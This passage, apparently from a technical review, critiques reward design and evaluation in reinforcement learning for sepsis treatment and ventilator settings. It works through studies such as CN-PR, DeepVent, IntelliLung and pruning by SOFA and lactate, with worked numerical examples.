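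The scoring gives good reason to suspect this. Yu and Huang converted each policy's return into mortality, using a curve fitted to past patients. Doctors' treatment should have a different return under each of the seven formulas, but the paper gives only one, −0.0294. If Yu and Huang scored each policy with its own formula, the returns are in different units and one curve can't convert them all. If they used the same formula for every policy, they don't say which. The conversion is also inconsistent, since the oxygen and clotting policy has a slightly higher return than the doctors but also a slightly higher estimated mortality.

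Policies would vary somewhat even if the reward stayed the same. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) retrained one kind of network on data from 7,956 patients with sepsis, varying one design choice at a time. They changed the reward, the length of a time step, the way the network summarised a patient's history, and the random seed, which sets the network's starting values. The policy was sensitive to all of these, including the seed, which has no medical meaning. Comparing rewards therefore requires several training runs per reward, each with a different seed, to show whether changing the reward affects the policy more than changing the seed does.

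### CN-PR: a reward from discharge summaries

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and better controlled comparison in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. They used 25,370 stays from MIMIC-IV, with 48 features, four-hour steps and the usual 25 pairs of doses. They changed only the reward and trained every policy with the same network and settings, using conservative Q-learning, which holds down the estimated value of treatments rarely seen in the records.

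One reward was for survival alone. Another combined SOFA and lactate with survival, using a variant of the 2017 formula that replaces the penalty for an unchanged SOFA score with a term based on the tanh of the number of organ systems with any SOFA points. Tanh is 0.76 for one organ, 0.96 for two and 1.00 for six, so this term barely separates mild illness from the failure of every organ. Tan and colleagues don't print the coefficients. They tested only one version of this combined reward, whereas researchers working on ventilators have varied the weight on intermediate rewards.

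A third reward used NEWS2, the National Early Warning Score 2, which adds up points for abnormal breathing, oxygen, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and consciousness. The penalty is the score divided by 20 at each step, and 1 for death. The penalty for death is too small, because a patient who dies early can lose less than one who survives. A survivor who spends 17 steps at a score of 6 loses 5.1 before discounting, while a patient who spends three steps at 12 and then dies loses 2.8. This makes the reward a weak baseline for judging other rewards.

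The new reward, CN-PR (Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards), begins with a language model reading each patient's discharge summary. The model, GPT-OSS-120B, rates the whole course from 1 to 5:

| Score | Course |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a rapid, possibly preventable collapse |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting damage, or left for end-of-life care |
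| 4 | Survived with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with good recovery |

It also rates, from 0 to 1, how informative the summary is about the treatment of sepsis. A second, much smaller network then learns a reward for each step from the patient's state and the doses given, without access to the summaries. It is trained on pairs of patients to give the one with the better score a higher total reward.

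### The preference loss

The starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. If R_i and R_j are the two patients' total rewards, the probability that patient i had the better course is

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Tan and colleagues train the network by minimising the following loss, averaged over many pairs, plus a small penalty that keeps the rewards from growing large:

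$$\Delta_{ij}\,\eta_i\,\eta_j\,\log\left(1+e^{\,m_0+\alpha\Delta_{ij}-(R_i-R_j)}\right)$$

Here Δ is the gap between the two scores, and η is each summary's relevance to sepsis. The constants m₀ and α set a margin by which the better patient's total should exceed the other's. Without the margin and the weights, the loss would be the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability.

Suppose one patient scored 5 with relevance 0.9 and another scored 2 with relevance 0.8. With invented constants of m₀ = α = 0.5, the margin is 2 and the weight is 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16. If the first patient's total is only 1 higher than the second's, the loss is 2.84. If it is 4 higher, the loss is 0.27, and widening the gap further would reduce it only slightly.

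The loss treats the scores as evenly spaced, much as SOFA does with its points. It requires the same margin for the step from 2 to 3, which separates death from survival, as for the step from 4 to 5, which separates partial from good recovery. The order is also debatable at the bottom of the scale. A patient with metastatic cancer who declines slowly and dies will usually score higher than a previously healthy patient who dies suddenly. This helps identify deaths that treatment might have prevented, but the score also partly reflects the illness the patient arrived with.

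The loss depends only on totals, so the credit-assignment problem remains. The network has to infer which steps went well from the states and doses that are common among patients with good scores. Tan and colleagues print a sample summary of a man with low blood pressure who came off norepinephrine quickly, received two coronary stents and went home. He scored 4 with a relevance of 0.82. The program will credit his fluids and vasopressors for a recovery that may have been due more to the stents.

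Because the reward takes doses as an input, confounding between dose and severity can affect the reward itself. Tan and colleagues report that, at SOFA scores below 5, higher doses of either treatment consistently lowered the learned reward. They consider this clinically plausible, and it may be, but confounding would produce the same result.

Before training the policy, they cut off extreme step rewards and passed the rest through tanh. Tanh preserves the ranking of individual step rewards but can reverse the ranking of whole stays by total reward. For example, with a scale of 1, the total for a stay with raw rewards of 3, 0 and 0 falls from 3 to 0.995, while the total for a stay with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 falls only from 2.7 to 2.15.

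### How well the scores match clinicians' judgement

Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. They agreed exactly with the language model 72% of the time and with each other 74% of the time. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.910 between model and clinician and 0.917 between clinicians. Relevance ratings were less consistent, at 0.661 and 0.684.

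So the language model reads a summary about as well as a doctor does, which matters because a reward built on misread notes would be worthless. Some of the agreement is easy to reach, though, since no reader should confuse a death with a good recovery. Because everyone read the same summary, the check also can't test whether the summary is a fair guide to how good the treatment was.

### Adding SOFA and lactate did not help

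Tan and colleagues next compared each record's total reward with what happened to the patient. Their main measure of recovery was organ-support-free days, the number of days in the first seven on which a patient was alive and needed no vasopressor, ventilator or dialysis. They also measured the time until shock resolved, defined as 12 hours in a row with no vasopressor and no pressure below 65. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1.

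| Reward | Support-free days | Time to shock resolution | Death in hospital | Discharge destination | Support-free days, Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.57 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.64 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.63 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| NEWS2 | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.48 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

The reward that includes SOFA and lactate tracks organ support less well than survival alone does (0.30 against 0.38), even though SOFA and lactate are supposed to add information about organs that survival leaves out. It is also no better at tracking time to shock resolution or discharge destination.

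Rewarding change in the SOFA score could explain this. A patient who arrives on a ventilator with a score of 12 and improves to 4 earns a large reward, despite days of organ support. One who arrives at 2, stays there and never needs support earns almost nothing for SOFA. The reward for survival doesn't favour the sicker patient in this way.

The reward for survival has a correlation of only −0.64 with death, probably because discounting gives survivors with shorter records slightly higher totals. When about 15% of patients die, a reward that ranks every survivor above every patient who died, with no ties, has a correlation of about −0.62 with death. Discounting also helps to explain the 0.38, since patients with short stays tend to need less organ support.

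These correlations, like those used to select medR's reward, describe patients whom doctors treated, so they don't prove that SOFA and lactate are useless for training. But they remove one of the usual arguments for the two markers, that adding them makes the reward a fuller measure of how patients fare.

### Summaries written after the outcome

CN-PR has the highest correlation with support-free days, but it was built using information that overlaps with the outcomes it was tested against. Tan and colleagues gave the language model each patient's dialysis status on arrival and at discharge, length of stay, condition at discharge and often the destination. They instructed it that new dialysis lasting beyond discharge strongly favours a score of 3, and that going home generally reflects good recovery. They then tested the reward against days without dialysis and against a scale of discharge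 destinations with home at the top. The correlation of 0.59 with destination therefore partly reflects the information and instructions given to the model. The learned reward also takes ventilation and vasopressor dose as inputs, and these are two of the three treatments used to calculate support-free days.

Doctors write the summaries knowing how the stay ended, and this hindsight adds to the problem. Two patients might get the same dose of norepinephrine at the same point in the same illness. If one recovers and the other dies, her summary might describe a prompt response to treatment and his might describe shock that nothing could reverse. The language model could then give her course a 5 and his a 2, even though the decision was the same. A survival reward has the same weakness, but its designers don't present it as a judgement of the treatment.

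Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients and retrained the reward, and the correlations nearly vanished. This rules out an artefact of the training procedure but not hindsight, because shuffling removes the effect of hindsight along with any other link between the scores and the patients. A better test would be to train a reward in the same way on pairs ranked directly by support-free days, with no language model. If it did as well as CN-PR, the summaries would be adding nothing on that measure.

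### Agreement with a policy, and why it can mislead

To judge the policies, Tan and colleagues measured how far each patient's actual doses were from the recommended ones. Doses have levels from 0 to 4. If a policy recommends level 2 for fluid and 1 for vasopressor, and the doctors gave 4 and 1, the distance for that step is 2. They averaged this distance over each patient's stay and regressed outcomes on it, adjusting for age, other illnesses and, at baseline, SOFA, lactate, ventilation and shock index (heart rate divided by systolic pressure).

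They chose this method because each policy had learned from a different reward, which in their view makes the usual value estimates impossible to compare. But the estimates could be compared if every policy were scored on the same reward, as when Sukovic and Radanovic scored all their policies on survival alone.

The table shows the difference in outcome associated with one standard deviation more disagreement.

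| Policy trained on | Odds of death in hospital | Support-free days | Hours to shock resolution | Fluid given per step (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | +62% | −0.84 | +7.8 | +60.7 |
| SOFA and lactate | +65% | −0.64 | +5.4 | +16.8 |
| Survival only | +65% | −0.62 | +5.1 | +17.8 |
| NEWS2 | +36% | −0.49 | +6.5 | +32.0 |
| Nothing (random doses) | −1% | +0.21 | −4.2 | +14.5 |

The policies trained with and without SOFA and lactate are almost indistinguishable. CN-PR has the strongest associations with recovery, and Tan and colleagues suggest that its policy achieves good outcomes with less treatment. They describe these as associations, not causal effects.

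The last row shows that such associations may mean little. Disagreeing with random doses was associated with shock resolving 4.2 hours sooner (95% interval 3.5 to 4.8 hours). This association is about four-fifths the size of the survival-only policy's, in the opposite direction, even though the random policy contains no medical knowledge. Tan and colleagues nevertheless describe the random policy's results as weak or inconsistent, and treat that as a sign that the other results are real.

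A simple calculation explains how this can happen. The patients below are invented, and each stays on one level of vasopressor throughout.

| Patient | Vasopressor level | Support-free days | Distance from never treating | Average distance from random doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Moderately ill | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Severely ill | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

Patients whose treatment matches a policy of never treating have the best outcomes because they needed no treatment. With a policy of random doses, the best outcomes are instead among patients whose treatment differs most from the policy. The healthiest patients receive level 0, which is at one end of the scale and therefore further on average from a random dose than level 1 or 2. Neither policy was used to treat anyone, so neither caused these differences in outcome.

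A learned policy that recommends low doses benefits in the same way as a policy of never treating. The CN-PR policy favoured minimal treatment for less ill patients and moderate fluid with selective vasopressor for sicker ones. Some of its associations are close to circular. If a policy recommends little fluid, the patients furthest from it are by definition those who received a lot, so the 60.7 ml figure mostly reflects the policy's low doses. A patient on a vasopressor also counts as still being in shock and needing organ support, so higher doses are associated with worse outcomes on both measures by construction.

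Adjusting for illness at baseline doesn't fix this, because two patients can look the same on arrival and one can deteriorate on the second day and need more drug. The random policy's associations remained after this adjustment, which is direct evidence that adjusting was not enough.

The regressions refine an older check, the plot of mortality against dose difference. In an early paper, *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), Raghu's team took low mortality at zero difference as evidence that the learned policy was valid. Gottesman and colleagues later showed how misleading such plots can be. Tan and colleagues improve on the plots by adjusting for baseline illness, but they don't include a policy of never treating, which would have been the more revealing control.

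The same problem can arise with other drugs. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) compares two policies for painkillers and sedatives. For the sedative propofol, agreement with the policy that tended to use lower doses was associated with lower mortality, and agreement with the other policy was associated with higher mortality. Lower doses may well be safer, but the same pattern would appear if less ill patients needed less sedation and the dose made no difference.

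### The Amsterdam patients

Tan and colleagues repeated the work on 4,404 patients from a hospital in Amsterdam, 22% of whom died. Some measurements were missing there, so they trained a version of the CN-PR reward on the features both databases shared and applied it without further adjustment. It again had the highest correlation with support-free days, at 0.74, but a reward based on survival alone reached 0.68. The CN-PR reward carries over to another hospital and country, though its lead is smaller there.

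Tan and colleagues then retrained the policies on the Dutch records. One standard deviation more disagreement with the CN-PR policy was associated with 0.59 fewer support-free days, compared with 0.52 for the survival-only policy and 0.47 for the SOFA and lactate policy, and the intervals overlap. For time to shock resolution, NEWS2 fell from second place to last among the trained policies, although Tan and colleagues state that the order of the policies was consistent across the two databases. Disagreement with random doses was associated with 27% higher odds of death in the Dutch data but showed no association in the American data.

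## Ventilator settings: how the weight on intermediate rewards changes the policy

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone. Its settings affect the oxygen in the blood within minutes, so oxygenation is an obvious candidate for an intermediate reward. The two settings that matter most here are FiO2 and PEEP. FiO2 (fraction of inspired oxygen) is the share of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes, from 21% (ordinary air) to 100%. PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure) is the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath to stop them collapsing.

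Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* that too little PEEP lets parts of the lung collapse, while too much reduces the blood returning to the heart and therefore the heart's output. Too little oxygen damages the organs, and too much is toxic to the lungs. Doctors have not agreed on the best values for either setting.

Oxygenation is usually measured by the PaO2/FiO2 ratio, which is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood (PaO2) divided by FiO2. The ratio is used to score the lungs in the SOFA score. Doctors also use it to grade acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of the lungs, as mild at 300 mmHg or below, moderate at 200 or below and severe at 100 or below. Lower ratios are only weakly associated with higher mortality. *PaO2/FiO2 and SpO2/FiO2 ratios revisited* (Nasa, Battaglini and colleagues,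 2026) cites an area under the curve of 0.577 for predicting death from these grades, where 0.5 is chance. Improving the ratio may not help patients survive, since in one large trial the group with better early oxygenation had higher mortality.

### The treatment is in the denominator

Suppose a patient's PaO2 is 80 mmHg and a doctor lowers FiO2 from 60% to 45%. If nobody takes a new blood sample, the calculated PaO2/FiO2 ratio rises from 80/0.60 = 133 to 80/0.45 = 178. A program that calculates the ratio from the current FiO2 and the last known PaO2 would receive a reward for this rise, although no measurement shows that the patient has improved.

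New blood samples don't fully solve the problem. Karbing, Kjærgaard and colleagues (2007), in *Variation in the PaO2/FiO2 ratio with FiO2*, tested each patient at four to eight oxygen levels and fitted a model of how oxygen passes from lung to blood. The first row below comes from their model fitted to one real patient, and the second comes from a simulation. The lungs stay the same within each row. The PaO2 values are the ratio multiplied by FiO2.

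| Case | FiO2 | PaO2 (mmHg) | PaO2/FiO2 (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to a patient | 21% → 43% | 71 → 110 | 338 → 255 |
| Simulated | 26% → 35% | 64 → 108 | 247 → 309 |

In both cases, more inspired oxygen raises blood oxygen, but the ratio falls by a quarter in one and rises by a quarter in the other. It tends to fall when some blood bypasses the working parts of the lung, because extra oxygen barely reaches that blood. It tends to rise when air and blood both reach the lung but in poorly matched amounts, which a little extra oxygen can overcome. In about 30% of cases, changing FiO2 within a clinically reasonable range moved the patient into a different disease category.

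Higher PEEP raises PaO2, the numerator of the ratio, so the same patient can count as having milder disease (*P/FP ratio*). *Redefining ARDS* cites a study in which doctors reassessed patients after half an hour on PEEP of at least 10 cmH2O and FiO2 of at least 50%. More than a third no longer met the criteria for ARDS.

Some of that improvement may be real, because PEEP can reopen collapsed lung. But *Personalized mechanical ventilation in acute respiratory distress syndrome* notes that PEEP also affects how much blood the heart pumps. If higher PEEP raises blood oxygen saturation from 92% to 95% but cuts the heart's output by 10%, the organs receive about 7% less oxygen, even though the ratio has improved.

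### Survival, illness scores and days off the ventilator

Three ventilation systems avoid rewarding the ratio directly. One is VentAI, which Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) described in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*. It sets PEEP, FiO2 and tidal volume (the size of each breath) every four hours, and its only reward is +100 if the patient lives or −100 if the patient dies. Under WIS, it scored 83.3 on MIMIC-III and 84.1 on a second American database, compared with 51.1 for doctors.

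The figure of 51.1 for the doctors is probably too low, because it comes from a learned model of their care. In MIMIC-III, 15.8% of the patients died within 90 days, which would give an average of about 68 before discounting. Peine and colleagues also report an advantage about half as large when they compare VentAI with what doctors actually did.

VentAI chose tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 ml/kg about three times as often as doctors did, and FiO2 above 55% about 60% less often. Smaller breaths are in line with guidelines, so a survival reward can lead to sensible settings without rewarding oxygenation. VentAI's designers suggest that a more specific reward, such as one for avoiding lung injury from the ventilator, might connect settings to outcomes more directly.

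DeepVent chooses the same three settings but adds an intermediate reward. In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues based this reward on the change in APACHE II, a score that combines vital signs and blood tests to measure how ill a patient is. They removed FiO2 and breathing rate from the score so that the program would not be rewarded just for choosing normal-looking settings. The terminal reward is +1 if the patient is alive at 90 days and −1 if not.

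DeepVent was trained with and without the intermediate reward, and both versions were scored on survival alone, which makes the comparison unusually fair. DeepVent scored 0.743 with the intermediate reward and 0.729 without it, while doctors scored 0.502. The 0.014 difference corresponds to less than one percentage point of mortality. The scores come from fitted Q evaluation, which trains another network to estimate a policy's value and can overrate treatments that are rare in the records.

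The formula in the paper subtracts the old APACHE II score from the new one, so the reward increases when a patient gets sicker. This is presumably a misprint, since the text describes a reward for improvement.

The effect of DeepVent's intermediate reward depends on the discount factor as well as the weight. Kondrup and colleagues trained DeepVent with γ = 0.75, far below the usual 0.99. Over a full 72-hour record of 18 steps, the reward for survival is worth only 0.75¹⁷, or 0.0075, at the first step. The difference between certain survival and certain death is then 0.015, whereas an immediate improvement of a tenth of the APACHE II range is worth 0.1. So early in a long record, the program learns almost entirely from the illness score, even though the terminal reward is larger in the formula.

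Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, argue that mortality depends on too many other things to be a good measure of ventilation. Their system chooses six ventilator settings every hour. Its reward has three parts:

- up to 1 point an hour for keeping seven measurements within safe ranges
- a penalty of 1 point an hour for time on the ventilator
- a term for ventilator-free days, usually the days in the first month on which a patient is alive and off the ventilator.

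The safe range for PaO2 is 55 to 80 mmHg, so the program gains nothing by pushing oxygen ever higher.

The team found that a terminal reward of ±100 for mortality outweighed the rewards for staying in the safe ranges. The correlation between the learned Q-values and patients' time in range was 0.37 when the terminal reward was based on ventilator-free days, but only 0.04 when it was based on mortality. This is because, over 100 hours with γ = 0.99, being in range 70% of the time instead of 50% adds about 13 points, while the difference between survival and death is about 74.

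The higher correlation shows that the ranges influenced the program, but it doesn't show that patients would do better. The main aim was to shorten ventilation, yet the correlation between Q-values and time on the ventilator was −0.33 with either reward. The trained policies scored between −6.90 and −3.02, compared with −8.83 for doctors. However, the highest-scoring policy also differed most from the recorded treatments, and such estimates become less reliable as that difference grows.

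The ventilator-free term can also score a patient who dies above one who survives, because Yousuf and colleagues count the days between coming off the ventilator and death. With a 30-day limit, a patient who comes off on day 5 and dies on day 20 gets 15 days, while one who comes off on day 20 and survives gets 10.

The team also adds this term every hour instead of once. For a patient within every safe range, the first two parts of the reward cancel, leaving only the ventilator-free term. With γ = 0.99, it adds up to about 21 times its weight for one day of ventilation and 63 times for eight days, so the longer course receives more reward. The team argues that the term avoids this problem because it shrinks to zero as ventilation approaches the limit, but the shrinking only discourages very long courses. The negative correlation with time on the ventilator suggests that the problem did not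 dominate in practice.

### One reward with six weights

All of these designers chose one balance between short-term markers and final outcomes. Roggeveen and colleagues tried six. They used 1,118 admissions of COVID-19 patients from a Dutch intensive care database, with an average stay of 12.8 days and a decision every hour. The program chose a range for PEEP and one for FiO2, or no invasive ventilation. The reward is

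$$R = w\,R_{\text{intermediate}} + R_{\text{terminal}}$$

The terminal part applies only at the last step. The weight w was 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8.

The intermediate reward depends on the PaO2/FiO2 ratio and dead space, the part of each breath that reaches the lungs but removes no carbon dioxide. The team's supplement, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, lists the points. A ratio above 300 earns 3 points an hour. For a ventilated patient, a stable ratio between 150 and 300 earns 1 point, and a stable ratio below 150 loses 1. Below 300, changes of more than 20% also earn or lose a point. Similar rules apply to dead space.

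As printed, the rules for change penalise a rising ratio and reward rising dead space, the reverse of what doctors want. Both rules would make sense if the team subtracted the new value from the old one, but the supplement doesn't say how change was calculated.

The terminal part gives these points:

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | −300 within 3 days; −200 from day 3 to 7; −100 from day 7 to 28; −200 later |
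| Death in hospital after intensive care | −300 to −10, with smaller penalties for later deaths |
| Survivor's discharge from intensive care | +150 within 3 days; +100 from day 3 to 7; +50 from day 7 to 28 |
| Survivor's discharge from hospital | +150 to home; +50 or +10 to a care facility |

A patient who leaves intensive care on day 10 and later goes home gets 200 points, while one who dies there on day 10 loses 100. This 300-point difference lets us convert the hourly points into an equivalent change in the chance of survival. The table compares a day at a stable ratio of 160 with a day at 140, ignoring discounting.

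| Weight | Extra points for the day at 160 | Equivalent change in the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 4 percentage points |
| 1 | 48 | 16 percentage points |
| 8 | 384 | 128 percentage points |

At the highest weight, one day slightly above the threshold counts for more than the difference between certain death and certain survival. But a small change in the oxygen setting could move a day from one side of the threshold to the other, since a PaO2 of 72 mmHg gives a PaO2/FiO2 ratio of 160 at an FiO2 of 45% and about 140 at 51%.

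The reward for a high ratio also works against the reward for a short stay. If a patient with a ratio above 300 stays in intensive care until day 6 instead of leaving on day 2, the four extra days add 288 points before weighting, while the terminal reward falls by only 50. Even at the lowest weight, which reduces the 288 points to 72, the longer stay scores higher before discounting. The program doesn't control discharge, but it could overvalue settings that tend to precede long stays.

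### Scoring each policy under the other weights

Roggeveen and colleagues trained 69,120 models, covering the six weights and many network designs and training settings. They derived two policies from each model. One always took the action with the highest Q-value. The other, called "king-knight", could change PEEP and FiO2 by at most one level at a time, like a king on a chessboard, and could stop ventilation only from certain settings. The team hoped these limits would prevent dangerous jumps.

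Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well in the first off-policy evaluation. The team then applied what they call cross off-policy evaluation, which takes a policy trained with one weight and scores it with the other five. Only 9,635 policies passed, so 44% of those that did well at first failed when the weight changed. A study with a single reward function could not have detected these failures.

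The next table illustrates this with three invented policies. Each number is the policy's advantage over doctors, in reward points. The last three columns follow from the formula for R.

| Policy | Intermediate part | Terminal part | w = 0.25 | w = 1 | w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | +20 | +17.5 | +10 | −60 |
| B | +20 | −10 | −5 | +10 | +150 |
| C | +60 | −10 | +5 | +50 | +470 |

All three policies beat the doctors at a weight of 1. Policies A and B each fail to do so at one end of the range, and only policy C beats the doctors at every weight. But C's terminal outcomes are worse than the doctors', by the equivalent of about 3 percentage points of survival. C still scores higher overall because even the lowest weight gives enough credit for oxygenation and dead space to offset that loss. Policy A is the only one that improves survival and discharge, but it doesn't beat the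 doctors at every weight because it gives up some oxygenation.

The true value of a policy changes linearly with the weight, so a policy that beats the doctors at both 0.25 and 8 also beats them at every weight in between, and the four middle weights add little. The estimates in the real evaluation may not be exactly linear, because the team's estimator combines importance sampling with a fitted model. It would be more useful to score the policies at a weight of zero, where only the terminal outcomes count, a test that Policy C would fail.

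So passing shows that a policy's estimated advantage doesn't depend on one particular balance of the two parts, but not that either part is a good measure. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires each part to reflect a desirable outcome on its own. That is doubtful for the intermediate part because the ratio depends on FiO2, and changing the weight from 0.25 to 8 only multiplies the same error.

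Cross-evaluation also uses the same patients each time, so changing the weight doesn't remove confounding between oxygen and severity. With about 335 admissions set aside for testing, some of the 138,240 policies would score well by luck. Rescoring them on the same admissions can't correct for this, but testing them on new patients could.

Roggeveen and colleagues didn't rely on scores alone, because a high-scoring model could still be biased. One model's policies were in the top tenth and had positive results in every evaluation. But when the team plotted its Q-values, the values for PEEP of 10 to 14 with FiO2 of 80 to 100% were far below those for every other setting. A policy based on that model would rarely recommend this combination, even for patients who needed it. The team says this bias could rule the model out for clinical use.

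They don't explain the bias, but confounding is a plausible cause. Doctors use that much oxygen mainly for patients with very poor lungs. A PaO2 of 80 mmHg at an FiO2 of 90% gives a ratio of 89, which is penalised by one point every hour even if the setting is keeping the patient alive.

The team also suggests alerting doctors when the program's preferred action has a much higher Q-value than the one they chose. But if a policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the doctor's action can never score higher, because both scores are the program's own estimates. The biased model would also raise these alerts whenever a doctor used the combination it undervalues.

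Roggeveen and colleagues propose that patients could help choose the reward, for example by saying whether they care more about survival or quality of life. That makes sense for the terminal part of the reward, which includes going home, but less sense for w, since no patient wants a higher PaO2/FiO2 ratio for its own sake.

### Other evidence that the weight matters

The sepsis experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. Their standard reward was the hourly change in a patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days. They also tried long-term rewards that combined survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, with a constant C setting the balance between the two. At high values of C, the reward depends almost entirely on survival time.

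With every long-term reward, the program chose high fluid doses more often than with the standard reward, and its recommendations varied considerably with C. At C = 100, it chose the largest fluid dose 40% of the time. The long-term policies also varied more between training runs that differed only in the random seed, which fits the credit-assignment argument for intermediate rewards. However, the team trained for only 15,000 steps in this experiment instead of 100,000, so unfinished training may explain some of the variation.

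More worryingly, policies from different seeds had similar estimated values, so the estimates gave no basis for choosing between them. Lu and colleagues suggest finding situations where differently trained policies agree, then having clinicians check those recommendations. This would leave far fewer recommendations to test, though the policies could still share an error.

Another approach is to restrict the choice of rewards before training. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, search for reward functions whose policies perform similarly to past care and can be evaluated with confidence from the records. They applied this method to taking patients off ventilators. It would exclude weights that lead to extreme recommendations, but a reward whose policy can be evaluated with confidence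 can still measure the wrong thing.

Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup (2025), in *Reward the Reward Designer*, argue that reward design is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning in medicine. They want researchers to benchmark reward functions and publish them as standalone contributions. Basu and Precup also worked on DeepVent. Xu and colleagues, who built medR, also complain that the field has few benchmarks and no guidelines for designing rewards.

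The ventilation papers support the case for publishing rewards as working code with a few example patients. Readers could then check within minutes whether the sign problems in DeepVent's formula and the Dutch supplement are only misprints. A benchmark would also have to score every policy on the same patient outcomes, not on oxygenation.

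## Using organ-failure signals to exclude treatments instead of ranking them

Most of the reward functions so far combine markers and survival into a single number, so their designers have to decide how to weigh a SOFA point against survival. Multi-objective methods don't fix this weighting in advance. They keep the goals separate and learn a range of policies for different balances between them. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) compares three such methods with three that use a fixed balance, with survival and a short stay as the two goals.

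Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023), in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, also keep the goals separate but aim for a single policy. They suggest that SOFA and lactate may be too imprecise to identify the best treatment but good enough to identify bad ones. They therefore use these markers to exclude some treatments, then choose among the rest based on mortality.

They had first tried adding the markers to the survival reward in the usual way, with a range of weights. The policies with the lowest weight on the markers did best. A network learned the marker rewards best with small, slow corrections and the mortality reward best with larger ones, so no single setting suits a sum of the two, which may partly explain the result.

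### The two phases

The method uses five rewards. One, given at the end of the record, is +100 if the patient survives 90 days and −100 if not. The other four reward falls in SOFA and in lactate, each measured over one four-hour time step and over two. The first four steps below make up phase 1, and the last is phase 2.

1. Train a network that estimates five Q-values for each treatment, one per reward.
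2. For a given patient state, draw five random weights that add up to 1, and use them to combine each treatment's Q-values into a single score.
3. Pick one treatment at random, with higher-scoring treatments more likely.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 m times. Keep every treatment that came up at least once and discard the others.
5. Train a second network on the mortality reward alone, letting it choose only among the treatments that remain.

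In step 3, the probability of picking treatment a is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta\,w\cdot Q(s,b)}}$$

where w·Q is the weighted score. The parameter β sets how much the method prunes. At zero, every treatment is equally likely to come up. At high values, the top scorer nearly always wins, so few others survive. Shirali and colleagues set m to at least three times the number of treatments, which means at least 75 draws for the usual 25 dose pairs. A treatment whose average probability is well below 1/m will probably disappear.

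Phase 2 is ordinary Q-learning with a shorter menu. If Π(s′) is the set of treatments kept in the next state, the correction is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q'\!\left(s',\ \arg\max_{a'\in\Pi(s')}Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here r is the mortality reward, and Q′ is an older copy of the network that helps prevent overestimates. The markers affect this phase only through Π.

### Four treatments and three ways to choose

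The treatments and values below are invented. To keep the sums short, phase 1 uses only the two markers, SOFA and lactate. Each of the 20 draws gives SOFA 30%, 50% or 70% of the weight, with equal probability, and gives lactate the rest.

| Treatment | SOFA value | Lactate value | Mortality value | Chance of being kept, β = 20 | Chance of being kept, β = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 60 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
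| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 72 | 94% | Under 0.1% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 64 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| D | −0.30 | −0.20 | 50 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

With mild pruning, the method discards D and usually keeps the other three. It then selects B based on the mortality value. B's value of 72 corresponds to 14% of patients dying.

A weighted sum can lead to a different choice. If the designer divides the mortality value by 100 and adds the two marker values, A scores 1.20, B 1.37, C 1.44 and D zero. The program picks C, under which 18% of patients die, because C's large effect on lactate offsets the extra deaths in the score.

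With strict pruning, the new method also picks C. B is a compromise: no other treatment beats it on both markers, but it doesn't rank first under any weighting of the two. At β = 160, the method keeps only treatments that rank first under some weighting, so it removes B before comparing treatments on mortality. Pruning therefore protects the survival goal only if it is mild enough to keep the treatment that is best for survival.

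### A moon landing and 20,912 stays

Shirali and colleagues first tested the method on Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a program lands a spacecraft. The main reward comes at the end, and three intermediate rewards reflect the craft's shape and fuel use. After 500,000 rounds, a program trained only on the final reward averaged about −70, where −100 is the minimum. With pruning, the best return was around 50. The team concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since the program that used pruning had extra information.

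They then added random noise to the intermediate rewards. Pruning still worked well until the noise almost hid the signal, and then did only slightly better than no pruning. This is encouraging, but random noise averages out over many landings, whereas the errors in SOFA and lactate often run in one direction, as when norepinephrine raises SOFA, and more data doesn't correct them.

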